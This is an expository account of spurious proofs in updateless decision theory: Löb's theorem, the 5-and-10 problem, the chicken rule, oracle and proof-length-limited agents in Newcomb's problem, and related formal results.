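Line 1 follows from the code of U, and line 2 holds because PA can check the proof of line 1. Line 3 adds that the agent finds this proof and so values taking 5 at 5. Line 4 is trivial and introduces the assumption that the agent provably takes 5, on which lines 5 to 8 depend. Since A returns only one output, a proof that it returns 5 extends to a proof that it does not return 10, which gives line 5. Anything follows from a false statement, so line 6 can assign any value to taking 10, and the derivation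 uses 0. In line 7, the agent finds this vacuous conditional and values taking 10 at 0. In line 8, it compares 5 with 0 and takes 5.

Line 8 has the form that Löb's theorem requires, so PA proves that the agent takes 5. If PA is sound, the agent does take 5.

The two starred lines are the weak points. Each assumes that if a proof exists, the agent finds it before any proof that gives the same action a different value. If PA proves that the agent takes 5, then it proves every possible value for taking 10, including 0, 10 and a million. The agent acts on the first value it finds, so line 7 holds only if that value is 0. Line 3 needs a similar assumption, because PA cannot rule out that it is inconsistent and so also proves other values for taking 5.

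If both steps always worked, the same argument with the two actions swapped would prove that the agent takes 10. PA would then prove both A() = 5 and A() = 10, and would be inconsistent. So the derivation works only for certain search orders, and only if PA can prove that the agent follows one of them.

Such orders are easy to write down. Suppose the agent has a provability oracle and tries the possible values for each action one at a time, asking whether PA proves the corresponding conditional. For taking 5 it asks about 5 first, and for taking 10 it asks about 0 first. Both starred lines then hold, and the agent takes 5. If it asked about 10 first for taking 10, the oracle would answer "yes" because of the genuine theorem. The agent would then never ask about 0, so line 7 would fail and the agent would take 10. Benson-Tilsen later proved in general which action such an agent takes for each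 search order.

The agent makes no mistake in logic. It takes 5 because of the conditional "if A() = 10, then U() = 0", which is true because the agent doesn't take 10, even though the code of U returns 10 for taking 10. Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) makes the same point about an agent that has already acted on a spurious proof. By returning 5, the agent makes A() = 10 provably false, so any formal system that can follow the run will confirm the conditional, and checking the proof afterwards would reveal no error.

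The same failure can occur in Newcomb's problem. Nesov describes a contrived inference system that lists "if A() = 1, then U() = 0" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000" before anything else. An agent that uses this system takes both boxes and gets 1,000 instead of 1,000,000, and its choice makes both statements true. The order of the proofs therefore matters even when the system proves nothing false.

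### A proof that fulfils itself

Benson-Tilsen's derivation leaves open whether a real proof searcher would meet its conditions. Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs could cause problems for UDT agents, and Nesov and the LessWrong contributor orthonormal asked for a formal example. Slepnev (2012) supplied one that March in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, three months after the chicken rule appeared.

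In this example, the agent receives a proof from a separate program Q instead of searching for one itself. U returns 5 if the agent returns 1, and 10 otherwise. The agent checks whether the proof is a valid proof of a statement of the form "if I return *a*, then U() = *u*, and if I don't return *a*, then U() is at most *u*". If so, the agent returns *a*. If not, it solves the problem on its own. This test seems strict because the proof has to show that no other action would do better.

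Let X be the statement "if the agent returns 1, then U() = 5, and if it doesn't return 1, then U() is at most 5". Q goes through all possible proofs in order, looking for a proof of X, and hands it to the agent if it finds one. (Q is necessary because a proof cannot be long enough to contain a complete copy of itself.) Now suppose that X is provable:

- Q eventually finds a proof of X and passes it to the agent.
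- The agent checks the proof, finds it valid and returns 1.
- U returns 5, so the first half of X is true.
- The second half is true as well, because the agent did return 1.

So if X is provable, X is true. The formal system can verify this from the code of the three programs, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q therefore finds a proof, and the agent returns 1 and gets 5 when it could have gotten 10.

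Slepnev concludes that a proof searcher can be unsafe even if its arguments are guaranteed to be valid, since valid arguments can lead an agent to take arbitrary actions. The same applies to Dai's unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine". Slepnev argues that a searcher might go wrong by accident, even if it isn't designed, as Q is, to look for a proof of X and ignore the easy proof that returning 2 yields 10. Suppose that U runs a long, complicated computation before it returns 10. Any genuine proof that 2 is the best action has to work through that computation, while the spurious proof for 1 can skip it and stays about as long as before. A searcher that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs, which seems harmless, could then find the spurious proof first. If the long computation ended in 0 instead of 10, the same agent might choose correctly because of a spurious proof,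 so good results in a few test cases would be weak evidence that a searcher is reliable.

### Limits on proof length

Slepnev's first agent has some protection against spurious proofs, because it searches every proof up to the maximum length before it decides. In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent keeps searching even if it finds a spurious theorem that gives taking 10 a value of 0. If the limit is high enough, it also finds the genuine theorem that gives taking 10 a value of 10, and the guarantee then ensures that it gets at least 10. Line 8 of Benson-Tilsen's derivation fails for this agent, because finding a value of 0 for an action does not settle how the agent ranks it. In the discussion under *A model of UDT without proof limits*, Slepnev said that with a long enough search the genuine proofs "kill" the spurious ones.

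*Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) uses the same guarantee in a variant where the agent looks for lower bounds ("cousin_it" is Slepnev's username). The agent spends a fixed number of steps listing theorems of the form "if A() = *a*, then U() is at least *u*", then takes the action with the highest *u*. With enough steps and a sound formal system, it one-boxes in Newcomb's problem without needing an oracle or the chicken rule.

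One commenter proposed dropping the time limit and letting the agent act as soon as it had proved separate ranges of utility for the different actions. The post's author replied with a counterexample. Suppose the formal system quickly proves A() ≠ 1, meaning that the agent doesn't one-box. It can then prove that one-boxing yields exactly 0, and it correctly proves that two-boxing yields exactly 1,000. These ranges don't overlap, so the agent stops and takes both boxes, even though the system is sound. An agent that kept searching for long enough would have found the theorem that one-boxing yields a million.

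It is hard to choose a sufficient limit because it has to exceed the length of the genuine proof, and that length depends on U. Whatever limit a programmer picks, someone can write a universe containing a computation so long that the genuine proof exceeds the limit, and the agent may then find only a spurious one. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* objects that the limit is a "magic constant" in the agent's code, which nobody can derive from the universe program alone.

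An arbitrary cut-off would not be unusual in a practical program, but Slepnev and Nesov wanted to define the correct decision. In his slides *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, Slepnev asks what the correct decision is, "never mind the reasoning cost". A definition is unsatisfactory if changing the cut-off, which has nothing to do with the problem, can change the answer. But an agent with no limit needs another rule for when to stop searching. If it stops at the first theorem for each action, the 5-and-10 problem returns.

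Slepnev thought it a bigger problem that nobody could say exactly what separates a spurious conditional from a genuine one. In the comments on his halting oracle post, a reader suggested calling "if P, then Q" spurious if "not P" or Q alone has a shorter proof than the conditional. Slepnev answered that one could tamper with the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, and so lead this test into the kind of trap that Löb's theorem creates. A proof that the agent behaves correctly would then depend on the exact order in which the agent goes through proofs, and nobody knew how to reason formally about that. The same reader also suggested counting a conditional as genuine if its proof doesn't use the agent's code, as with the two theorems in Newcomb's problem. Slepnev replied that U is not neatly divided into the agent and everything else, and that an agent may have to study its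 own code to recognise a copy of itself.

Both suggestions would let the formal system prove spurious conditionals and then try to filter them out. The chicken rule, which Slepnev and Nesov combined with a provability oracle in December 2011, instead keeps a sound system from proving "A() ≠ *a*".

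## December 2011: the chicken rule and the independence of the action

Nesov worked out the rule in April 2011. In a comment under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, he quotes his wording from that time: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." If S proves that the agent won't take an action, then assuming that the agent takes it leads to a contradiction, which is the absurdity in the rule. At the time, members of a decision theory mailing list were studying agents without an oracle and trying out conditions that would guarantee such an agent found the proofs it needed. Nesov wasn't sure that anyone had published a proof using his condition. In December, Slepnev posted a thought experiment about an agent with an oracle, and Nesov pointed out that the rule gives a much nicer result there.

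### The three steps

Slepnev's agent has the source code of A and U, a formal system S and an oracle. It works as follows:

```
1. If S proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. For every action a, find a utility u such that S proves
   "if A() = a, then U() = u". If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest u found in step 2.
```

Step 1 is the chicken rule. Slepnev calls it "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. The agent in effect threatens to make S wrong, and if S is sound, it never has to carry out the threat. In Slepnev's version of step 2, the agent will "break down and cry because the universe is unfair" if it finds no value for some action.

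One reader suggested the milder rule of dropping step 1 and having step 3 choose the best action that S does not refute. But if S proved A() = 1, it would refute every other action, and the agent would return 1 however little it was worth. A reply in the discussion calls this fatalist, because the agent asks what the laws of nature imply it will do instead of what it should do. An agent that instead takes the refuted action can't end up taking an action just because S predicts it.

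### The agent in Newcomb's problem

Slepnev shows with two lemmas that the agent takes one box.

Lemma 1 is that S proves both "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000". Both statements have short proofs from the code of U, and these proofs use only the fact that the two calls to A return the same number.

Lemma 2 is that S proves no other utility for either action. Suppose S proved "if A() = 1, then U() = 42". By Lemma 1, it would also prove "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000". U() cannot be both, so S would prove A() ≠ 1. The agent would then return 1 in step 1, so S would have proved something false, which a sound S can't do. The same argument works for A() = 2 and for any other wrong number.

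S refutes neither action, so the agent passes step 1. In step 2, it finds 1,000,000 for one-boxing and 1,000 for two-boxing, and it can't find anything else. In step 3, it returns 1, and U returns 1,000,000.

A reader objected that a program that always returns 1 solves the problem without any proofs. That is true of this U, but Slepnev's agent uses the same code for many other universes. In the 5-and-10 problem, for instance, Benson-Tilsen's derivation needed the line "if PA proves that the agent takes 5, then it takes 5". That line no longer follows under the chicken rule, so Löb's theorem can't be used to prove that the agent takes 5. A proof that the agent takes 5 can be extended to a proof that it does not take 10, and the agent would then take 10. (If PA also proves that the agent does not take 5, and the agent checks 5 first, it takes 5, but then PA is inconsistent.) The agent finds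 a value of 5 for taking 5 and a value of 10 for taking 10, and takes 10.

### Why S can't settle the action

The proof that the agent's action is independent of S needs four assumptions:

- S is sound.
- The oracle always answers correctly whether S proves a statement.
- The agent has at least two actions, and finitely many.
- S proves that A() has only one value, so that from A() = 1 it can derive A() ≠ 2.

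The last is rarely in doubt. Benson-Tilsen requires the agent's description of its environment to be clear enough that such basic theorems have easy proofs.

Suppose that S refutes at least one action. In step 1, the agent goes through the actions in some order and returns the first one, *a*, that S refutes. Then S has proved A() ≠ *a*, but A() = *a*. This makes S unsound, contrary to the first assumption, so S refutes no action.

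S also does not prove A() = *a* for any action *a*. The agent has at least one other action *b*, so if S proved A() = *a*, it would also prove A() ≠ *b*, which is impossible because S refutes no action. Every statement of the form "A() = *a*" is therefore independent of S, including the true one.

This proof uses only step 1, so the independence does not depend on how the agent decides after that. It holds even for an agent that gives up in step 2, or for one that checks for refuted actions and then returns 1 in every universe without considering the consequences.

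One reader proposed an even simpler program, which returns *b* if S proves that it returns *a*, and returns *a* otherwise. For this program, "A() = *a*" is true exactly when S does not prove it, so the statement behaves like Gödel's sentence G. The reader concluded that S should not be called an oracle. Slepnev replied that every oracle in theoretical computer science fails to answer some questions about programs that call it, and that this one answers enough of them for the agent to decide.

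In Newcomb's problem, S can't prove the agent's winnings either. If S proved U() = 1,000,000, it could combine this with "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000" and conclude A() ≠ 2. Benson-Tilsen describes the strategy as making both the agent and the universe opaque, and objects that the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge. The agent does lose some self-knowledge, but only about which action it takes and any facts that would reveal that action. S can still prove what each action would lead to, and that the agent takes the same action as its copies.

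### A theory for each action

Independence is useful because it means that adding "A() = *a*" to S as a new axiom, for any one action *a*, leaves the system consistent. If the enlarged system were inconsistent, S could derive a contradiction from A() = *a*, and this would be a proof of A() ≠ *a*. S has no such proof. Adding both "A() = 1" and "A() = 2" would produce a contradiction.

The theorems of S plus "A() = *a*" are exactly the statements Q for which S proves "if A() = *a*, then Q". They form a theory of what follows from the action. This theory is consistent, so it contains at most one value for U(). In Newcomb's problem, the theory for one-boxing contains U() = 1,000,000 and the theory for two-boxing contains U() = 1,000. The theory for two-boxing contains false statements, since the agent doesn't two-box, but no contradiction. Without the rule, S might refute two-boxing, and the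 theory for two-boxing would then contain every statement, including U() = 0 and U() = 1,001,000.

### Soundness and consistency

Slepnev's readers soon asked whether consistency, a weaker assumption than soundness, would be enough. His first version of Lemma 2 had concluded that S would be inconsistent if it proved A() ≠ 1, but that requires S to prove A() = 1 as well. One reader considered the case where the agent checks two-boxing first and returns 2 if S proves A() ≠ 2. To prove that the agent returns 1, S would then have to prove that S does not prove A() ≠ 2. A consistent S can't prove that it fails to prove something, so the argument fails, and Slepnev corrected the lemma.

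However, consistency is enough for the action *a* that the agent checks first. An argument in the discussion under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* shows why.

```
1. If S proves A() ≠ a, then A() = a.
2. S proves line 1.
3. If S proves "S proves A() ≠ a", then S proves A() = a.
4. If S proves A() ≠ a, then S proves "S proves A() ≠ a".
5. If S proves A() ≠ a, then S proves A() = a.
```

Line 1 follows from the code, because the agent checks *a* first and returns *a* if S refutes it. S can prove this from the code too, which gives line 2, and line 3 follows. Line 4 holds because S can verify any given proof. Lines 3 and 4 together give line 5. So if S refuted *a*, it would prove both A() = *a* and A() ≠ *a*. A consistent S therefore does not refute the action that the agent checks first.

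The comment that gave this argument claimed that it carried over to the other actions. A reader who tried to carry it over, for an agent with two actions, could prove only something weaker. If S refutes the action *b* that the agent checks second, then S becomes inconsistent once "S is consistent" is added to it as an axiom. This can be derived as follows:

```
1. Suppose that S proves A() ≠ b.
2. S proves "S proves A() ≠ b".
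3. S proves "if S does not prove A() ≠ a, then A() = b".
4. S proves "S proves A() ≠ a".
5. S proves "if S proves A() ≠ a, then S is inconsistent".
6. S proves "S is inconsistent".
```

Line 3 follows from the code and line 2, because if the agent gets past the check on *a*, it finds that S refutes *b* and returns *b*. By line 1, S proves that the agent doesn't return *b*, so by line 3 it also proves that the agent never gets past the check on *a*, which is line 4. Line 5 is the earlier argument about *a*, formalized in S, and line 6 follows from lines 4 and 5. A system that proves its own inconsistency contradicts the axiom "S is consistent".

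S can be consistent and still prove that it is inconsistent. An example is the consistent but unsound system that results from adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA. It contains all of PA, so it proves that it is itself inconsistent. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem uses this system as S and checks one-boxing first:

- S proves that S is inconsistent, and an inconsistent system proves everything. So S proves "S proves A() ≠ 1".
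- From the code, S concludes that the agent returns 1 in step 1. So S proves A() = 1, and therefore A() ≠ 2.
- S is in fact consistent, so it does not also prove A() ≠ 1. The oracle answers "no" for one-boxing and the agent moves on.
- The oracle answers "yes" for two-boxing. The agent returns 2 and gets 1,000.

This agent never reaches step 2, where it would have compared the boxes. Its system S was consistent and its oracle was truthful, but it lost 999,000 because S proved a false statement about what is provable, so the safety of the chicken rule depends on the choice of S.

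For an agent with three actions, the proof needs one more condition. By the same reasoning, if S proved that the agent does not take the third action it checks, S would also prove that "S plus the axiom that S is consistent" is inconsistent. Each further action adds a similar condition. A sound S meets all of them. Since S is consistent, adding the axiom "S is consistent" gives another sound, and therefore consistent, system, and the same argument applies to that system. Soundness is a stronger assumption than the proof needs for any fixed number of actions, but it is simple to state and covers any number of actions and any order of checking.

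Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, arrived at the same condition in a different way. Nisan rewrote Slepnev's agent as a formula of PA with two actions, cooperating and defecting. The formula refers to itself using the technique that produces Gödel's sentence G. The agent never plays chicken if PA remains consistent when "PA is consistent" is added as an axiom. Nisan also proved that the agent defects if PA is inconsistent, and cooperates if PA is consistent but becomes inconsistent with this addition. In both cases, the agent takes an action that PA proves it won't take, and ignores the payoffs.

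### Coordinating with a copy

Slepnev says that his proof for Newcomb's problem transfers easily to the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents, even though each player has to predict the other and neither can prove what it will do. Nisan works through a case in which the players use the same formula but have different index numbers, so their sameness has to be proved. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Nisan's agent cooperates if PA proves that cooperating gives it more than defecting, and defects otherwise.

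The proof shows that the players choose the same action whether or not PA is consistent. If PA is inconsistent, both defect. If PA is consistent but adding its consistency as an axiom would make it inconsistent, both cooperate. In these two cases the chicken rule applies to both players, and to the same action, because they check their actions in the same order.

In the remaining case, neither plays chicken, and if either player cooperates, both do. Suppose one cooperates. Then PA must have proved a higher payoff for cooperating than for defecting. A cooperator can get only 1 or −1 and a defector only 0 or 2, so the proved payoffs must be 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. A cooperator gets 1 only if the other player cooperates, and a defector gets 0 only if the other defects, so PA has proved that the players act alike. The other player can use the same proof, so it cooperates too.

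This whole argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that the two players take the same action, and then that each gets 1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting. Both players find these proofs and cooperate. PA never proves that either of them cooperates.

Nisan's first proof used Löb's theorem. Slepnev commented that a properly symmetric agent shouldn't need the theorem, and Nisan later posted a proof without it. The later proof also made it possible to settle a version in which the two actions swap roles. That version had been harder because Nisan's agent needs a proof to cooperate but defects by default.

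### The proof from outside

The proof above shows that the agent returns 1 in Newcomb's problem, but S cannot prove A() = 1. One reader asked which system the proof takes place in, and why anyone should trust that system.

According to a reply, if S is PA, Slepnev's proof probably works in something like ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC can define truth for statements of arithmetic and prove that all theorems of PA are true. It can therefore prove that PA refutes neither action, and that the agent passes step 1, finds the values 1,000,000 and 1,000, and returns 1.

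S can carry out most of this reasoning. In the two-action case, it can prove "if S plus the axiom that S is consistent is itself consistent, then A() = 1". By Gödel's second theorem, S cannot prove the "if" part, because that part implies that S is consistent. S cannot prove Lemma 2 for the same reason, since the lemma is that S fails to prove certain statements, which also implies that S is consistent.

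The reader still objected that ZFC contains arithmetic, so if it proves A() = 1, it also proves A() ≠ 2, and the chicken rule should then make the agent return 2, which would make ZFC unsound. That would follow if the agent used ZFC as its formal system. But in step 1 the agent checks only what S proves, and here S is PA, so a ZFC proof of A() ≠ 2 doesn't trigger the rule. ZFC also proves every vacuous conditional about two-boxing, such as "if A() = 2, then U() = 0", but these do no harm because the agent does not use them to rank its actions.

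For every version of the agent, some systems can prove its action, but its own system S cannot, even if S is made stronger. An agent that uses ZFC as S works just as well, but step 1 then reacts to proofs in ZFC. If ZFC is sound, it can therefore no longer prove what the agent will do, and the outside proof has to assume the soundness of ZFC instead of that of PA.

The outside proof relies on the assumption that S is sound. When the reader questioned this, another participant replied that the agent already depends on an oracle that nobody can build, so assuming that PA is sound does little further harm. Few mathematicians would dispute that PA is sound. The assumption is riskier for an agent that uses a very strong or home-made system, because one false theorem of the wrong kind can trigger step 1, as it did for the agent that lost 999,000.

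### What "optimal" means for this agent

Slepnev wanted a definition of the correct decision without an arbitrary constant. The result in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* is optimality relative to S, meaning that if S proves a utility for every available action, the agent returns the action with the highest utility.

The oracle covers proofs of every length, so the agent can find the genuine theorem even if the universe contains a very long computation. The search order in step 2 doesn't matter, because S proves at most one value for each action. Earlier agents could stop at a spurious value because S might prove several values for the same action. The agent also receives the value it expects, since the conditional for the action it takes is true.

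The choice of S still matters. Suppose someone rewrites U so that the predictor's copy of the agent is hard to recognise. If S can prove that the new program is equivalent to the old one, the agent still takes one box. If the two are equivalent but S can't prove it, S may prove no value for some action, in which case the agent gives up. Even when S proves only one value for an action the agent doesn't take, that value may not be the intuitively right one. Lemma 1 supplies the right values in Newcomb's problem, but a different universe needs its own version of the lemma.

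Slepnev hoped that the universes in which the agent doesn't give up would roughly match the "fair" decision problems, in which the utility depends only on which action the agent takes, though he admitted he had no strong argument for this. A universe that rewards an agent for having a particular program, whatever that program returns, is unfair. Someone can design such a universe to punish any decision theory, so he did not consider these problems a good test. Problems that penalize the agent for computing time are also unfair in this sense, though a reader thought them important and less arbitrary than problems that punish a particular program.

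Another reader proposed that the agent assign a value of 0 to any action without a provable utility. Slepnev agreed that such an agent would work but did not want to call it optimal, because universes with missing values often come from games between players who differ, and he had no good solution for those games. A comment on the state of research described the case of identical programs with identical payoffs as trivial and that of different programs as moderately difficult, with "no foothold at all" for players with different payoffs. The agent's optimality guarantee is therefore strong but covers only a fairly narrow class of problems.

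### Opacity by other means

Nesov was at first excited about the theories of consequences. For any formal system true of the actual world, the chicken rule yields a consistent theory for every action, including the ones the agent won't take. This looked like a general construction of counterfactual worlds, which philosophers and logicians had long wanted. He then added that the construction was less interesting than he had suspected, because one can get the same theories by replacing A with another program whose output S can't determine, but which a stronger system proves equivalent to A.

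A program's action can be independent of S even if the program contains no chicken rule and does no deliberation. Suppose A is a program that returns 1. S proves A() = 1 and refutes A() = 2. Now replace A with a program A* that uses the oracle to check whether S proves 0 = 1, and returns 2 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. If S is sound, A* returns 1, just as A does, and ZFC can prove this when S is PA. But S can't prove A*() = 1, because that would prove its own consistency. It can't prove A*() = 2 either, because that is false. So "A*() = 1" and "A*() = 2" are both independent of S, and each can be added to S without contradiction.

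It is hard to make the replacement everywhere. Suppose someone replaces A with A* in the line of U where the agent acts, but overlooks the line where the predictor fills the box. S proves that A returns 1, and therefore that box2 contains 1,000,000. It then proves "if A*() = 2, then U() = 1,001,000", and two-boxing looks better by 1,000. To avoid this, one has to find every place where U depends on the agent. But finding out how the world depends on the agent was the problem the theories were supposed to solve, and Nesov concluded that anyone able to make every replacement has already solved it.

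This criticism applies more to the rule as a tool for analysing an agent that someone else has built than to the rule as a design for an agent. An agent with the chicken rule in its own code is opaque to S wherever that code runs, so its copies are opaque too and nobody has to look for them. Nesov noticed this possibility and wondered whether an agent that decided to make itself incomprehensible to S would be a formalisation of free will. But he did not see how to make an agent opaque from the outside, without the agent changing its own program.

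## 2012: the rule without an oracle, and when the agent can know its action

The December 2011 agent needs an oracle that nobody can build. In March 2012, Nesov described a version of the chicken rule for ordinary programs, as one use of a more general trick against prediction. An ordinary program that halts has a provable output, so S can prove the agent's action. This version of the rule can only ensure that the agent acts before it finds the proof.

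### The diagonal step

Nesov starts from the halting problem. If a Universal Predictor could work out for any program whether it halts, an agent could run it on the agent's own code and do the opposite of the answer, so there is no Universal Predictor. Nayakar and Srikanth use the same reasoning against a general predictor of agents. Nesov uses the term "diagonal step" for the part of the code that consults a prediction and then contradicts it, after Cantor's diagonal argument, which has the same structure.

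The diagonal step also works against weaker predictors, which can exist, provided the agent knows how the predictor works and has enough time to run it to the end. A predictor that always gives an answer will be wrong about this agent. A predictor that outputs only what it has proved in a sound system can't be wrong, so it outputs nothing. The chicken rule uses the same step against the agent's own formal system.

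### Guarding the first M steps

An agent without an oracle needs this protection only until it has decided. In Newcomb's problem, the two genuine conditionals have proofs that use the code of U and ignore the code of A. Let L be the length of the longer proof, counted in symbols. If the agent goes through all proofs in order of length, it has found a conditional for each action by the time it reaches length L, so it decides at that point or earlier. In outline, the agent works like this:

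```
1. Run the proof search for M steps. If it proves A() ≠ a
   for some action a, return a.
2. Go through the proofs in order of length until there is a theorem
   "if A() = a, then U() = u" for each action a.
3. Return the action with the highest u.
```

M must be large enough for step 1 to cover all proofs up to slightly longer than 2L. For example, suppose the proof of "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000" has 4,000 symbols and the proof of "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000" has 5,000, so L is 5,000. Suppose S also had a spurious 3,000-symbol proof of "if A() = 1, then U() = 0". Without step 1, the agent would find the spurious proof first, value one-boxing at 0 and take both boxes.

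But the spurious proof and the genuine proof about one-boxing give U() different values if A() = 1. Since U() has only one value, the two proofs together prove A() ≠ 1. If joining them takes 200 symbols, this refutation has 7,200 symbols. In the worst case, both proofs have 5,000 symbols and the refutation has 10,200, so the programmer chooses an M that covers proofs of up to 10,200 symbols. Step 1 would then find the refutation, the agent would return 1, and S would have proved the false statement A() ≠ 1. A sound S proves nothing false, so it has no spurious proof of 5,000 symbols or fewer. The agent therefore finds the genuine values in step 2 and takes one box.

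Much longer spurious proofs exist, because S eventually proves A() ≠ 2 and everything that follows from it. They don't affect the agent's choice, since the agent stops searching before it reaches them.

Nesov describes this as the same guarantee that the oracle version gives, except that the agent must know L. The finite version requires less of S, which only has to be consistent. If step 1 finds a proof of A() ≠ *a*, the agent returns *a*. Since the agent halts after finitely many steps, S can also prove A() = *a* by going through them, so S is inconsistent. The argument works for any number of actions and any order of checking. An agent that used PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" lost 999,000 with an oracle, but the finite agent can use that system safely.

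The finite agent is computable but far from practical. If the language of S has ten symbols, an agent that tries every string as a possible proof must check more than 10^10,200 strings to cover proofs of 10,200 symbols.

### Choosing the threshold

A commenter, endoself, objected that a larger threshold might change L. The threshold is part of the agent's code, and the code can affect the length of proofs about the agent, so for some agents no threshold might be large enough. Nesov agreed that this could happen. In the Newcomb example, L doesn't depend on the threshold because the proofs don't use the agent's code. In general, one needs a value of L that remains an upper bound after the threshold is raised to cover 2L.

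Whether such a value exists depends on how fast L grows. Let *g* be the maximum proof length that step 1 covers, and suppose again that joining two proofs takes 200 symbols. If the longest genuine proof has 5,000 + *g*/10 symbols, then *g* must be at least 10,200 + *g*/5, and 12,750 is enough. If it has 5,000 + *g*/2 symbols, *g* must be at least 10,200 + *g*, which is impossible. The objection matters most in universes that contain a disguised copy of the agent, since a proof in S may have to work through the copy's own step 1 to identify it.

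Slepnev's follow-up, *A model of UDT without proof limits*, removes the need to know L in advance. The agent first searches for a proof of a conditional for each action and records the length L of the proofs it needed. It then searches all proofs up to length 10^L for a refutation of any action, and applies the chicken rule if it finds one. If the agent had found a spurious proof of 3,000 symbols, it would search up to length 10^3000, which is enough to find the genuine proof and the refutation that follows from the two. As before, this can't happen if S is sound, so the agent never finds the spurious proof.

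A reader asked why the agent needs such a large margin, and suggested L + 1. That would be enough against spurious proofs that first refute an action and then derive the conditional from the refutation, because the refutation is shorter than the whole proof. One reply was that with L + 1, the same action could have two conditionals with different values and proofs of almost equal length, and there would be little reason to consider the slightly shorter proof the natural one. Another reply conceded that L + 1 should work in practice, and that the fast-growing margin was mainly there to reassure and to make it easier to prove things about the agent.

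The agent still fails if a spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the genuine one. Slepnev thought someone could probably construct a malicious universe where this happens, but hadn't found one. The proof of correctness also depends on how U is written, and it may fail for another program that returns the same value. Slepnev accepted this, since two worlds can return the same value and still pose different decision problems.

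### When the agent learns its action

S proves A() = 1, even though A searches through the proofs of S. Without an oracle, that search is a finite part of the run, so S can verify it like any other step. A commenter on Slepnev's follow-up had doubted that S could ever prove the output of such an agent.

This proof is too long for the agent to reach. The record of the run has to cover every string the agent checked, so in the Newcomb example it has more than 10 to the power of 10,200 symbols, while the agent only reads proofs of up to about 10,200 symbols. A comment under *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) adds that the record is longer than the run, because the obvious proof writes out the machine's memory at every step. If a run has 1,000 steps and adds one symbol to memory at each step, writing out the memory alone takes about 500,000 symbols.

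There might be a shorter proof that avoids the simulation, but the chicken rule limits how short it can be. If S had a 10,000-symbol proof of A() = 1, a few more symbols would turn it into a proof of A() ≠ 2. The agent would find that proof in step 1 and return 2, so S would prove both A() = 1 and A() = 2. Therefore, if S is consistent, every proof of the agent's action is longer than the proofs covered by step 1, or at most a few symbols shorter than the longest of them. Someone who keeps running the proof search after the agent has returned 1 will eventually find a proof of A() = 1.

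With an oracle, a sound S has no such proof at any length. The agent can learn its action only by taking it, observing the result and adding "A() = 1" to S as a new axiom. The axiom is true, so the enlarged system is sound if S was. It also refutes A() = 2, so the agent couldn't use it to compare the actions again, but it has already finished comparing them. If a programmer builds a new agent that uses the enlarged system in its own step 1, the system can prove what the old agent did but can't rule out any action for the new one.

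Only the oracle version strictly rests on incompleteness. There, "A() = 1" is true, but S can neither prove nor refute it, so a longer search would not help. In the finite version, S can prove which action the agent takes, and the agent is ignorant of it only because it stops searching before it finds the proof.

The two versions differ in the same way as two statements about consistency. If S is consistent, it can't prove that it has no contradictions. But a commenter under *A model of UDT without proof limits* cites results showing that, for each number *n*, set theory can prove that it has no contradiction with a proof of length *n* or less. The length of these proofs grows only polynomially with *n*. The commenter suggested that an agent's formal system might prove such a statement for the lengths that matter to the agent. A finite agent with enough time for the longer proof can therefore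 know that its system has no contradiction within those lengths, although Gödel's theorem rules out a proof of full consistency.

### Predictable only under an assumption

An agent would often hurt itself by hiding its action from everyone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that can prove nothing about its opponent knows only that cooperating yields 0 or 2 and defecting yields 1 or 3, so it has no proof that cooperating is better, whatever the opponent would have done.

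Nesov therefore calls an action unconditionally predictable if S proves, within the available steps, which action the agent takes, and conditionally predictable if S proves what happens on the assumption that some agent acts in a certain way. Let A1 and A2 be the two players. The chicken rule prevents S from proving "A1 cooperates", but S can still prove "if A1 cooperates, then A2 cooperates" and "if A1 defects, then A2 defects". These conditionals are enough for two copies of the same agent to cooperate.

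Nesov suggested in the comments that controlling an event may mean that the agent can't predict the event outright but can predict it given each of its own actions. The content of the second box in Newcomb's problem is such an event. If S could prove outright that the box was full, it would be full whichever action the agent took, and the agent would gain nothing by taking only one box.

One drawback of defining control this way is that material conditionals have no direction. "If A1 defects, then A2 defects" implies that if A2 cooperates, A1 cooperates. By this definition, then, each player controls the other, and the predictor in Newcomb's problem controls the agent as much as the agent controls the predictor. A defender of causal decision theory would take this as evidence that the conditionals express a correlation. This is less of a problem for UDT, because UDT only requires working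 out what follows from each output.

### A strong agent and a weak predictor

Nesov's last application is to a problem that Gary Drescher posed in 2010, called Agent Simulates Predictor. It is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has little computing power and an agent that has a great deal. If P() is the prediction, the universe looks like this:

```
if P() = 1, then box2 = 1,000,000; otherwise box2 = 0
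if A() = 1, then return box2; otherwise return box2 + 1,000
```

The agent can simulate the predictor from start to finish. Whatever the simulation shows, S then proves a fixed value for box2, and two-boxing yields 1,000 more than one-boxing. The predictor is too weak to simulate the agent, but it can follow this general reasoning, so it predicts two-boxing and leaves box2 empty. The agent gets 1,000, while a weaker agent that couldn't simulate the predictor might have received the million.

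The chicken rule as described so far doesn't help, because it only stops the agent from proving in advance what it will do. Here the agent must also be unable to prove what the prediction is while it compares its options, and the predictor is too weak to ensure this. Nesov proposed that the agent ensure it instead. Suppose the predictor predicts one-boxing only if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes, and otherwise predicts two-boxing. The agent gets an additional diagonal step: if it proves within its first M steps that the predictor predicts one-boxing, it takes both boxes. If both formal systems are sound, the agent can't find such a proof, so it can't prove within M steps that the box is full. If it did, the predictor would have proved A() = 1 and the agent would take one box, but the new step would make it take both.

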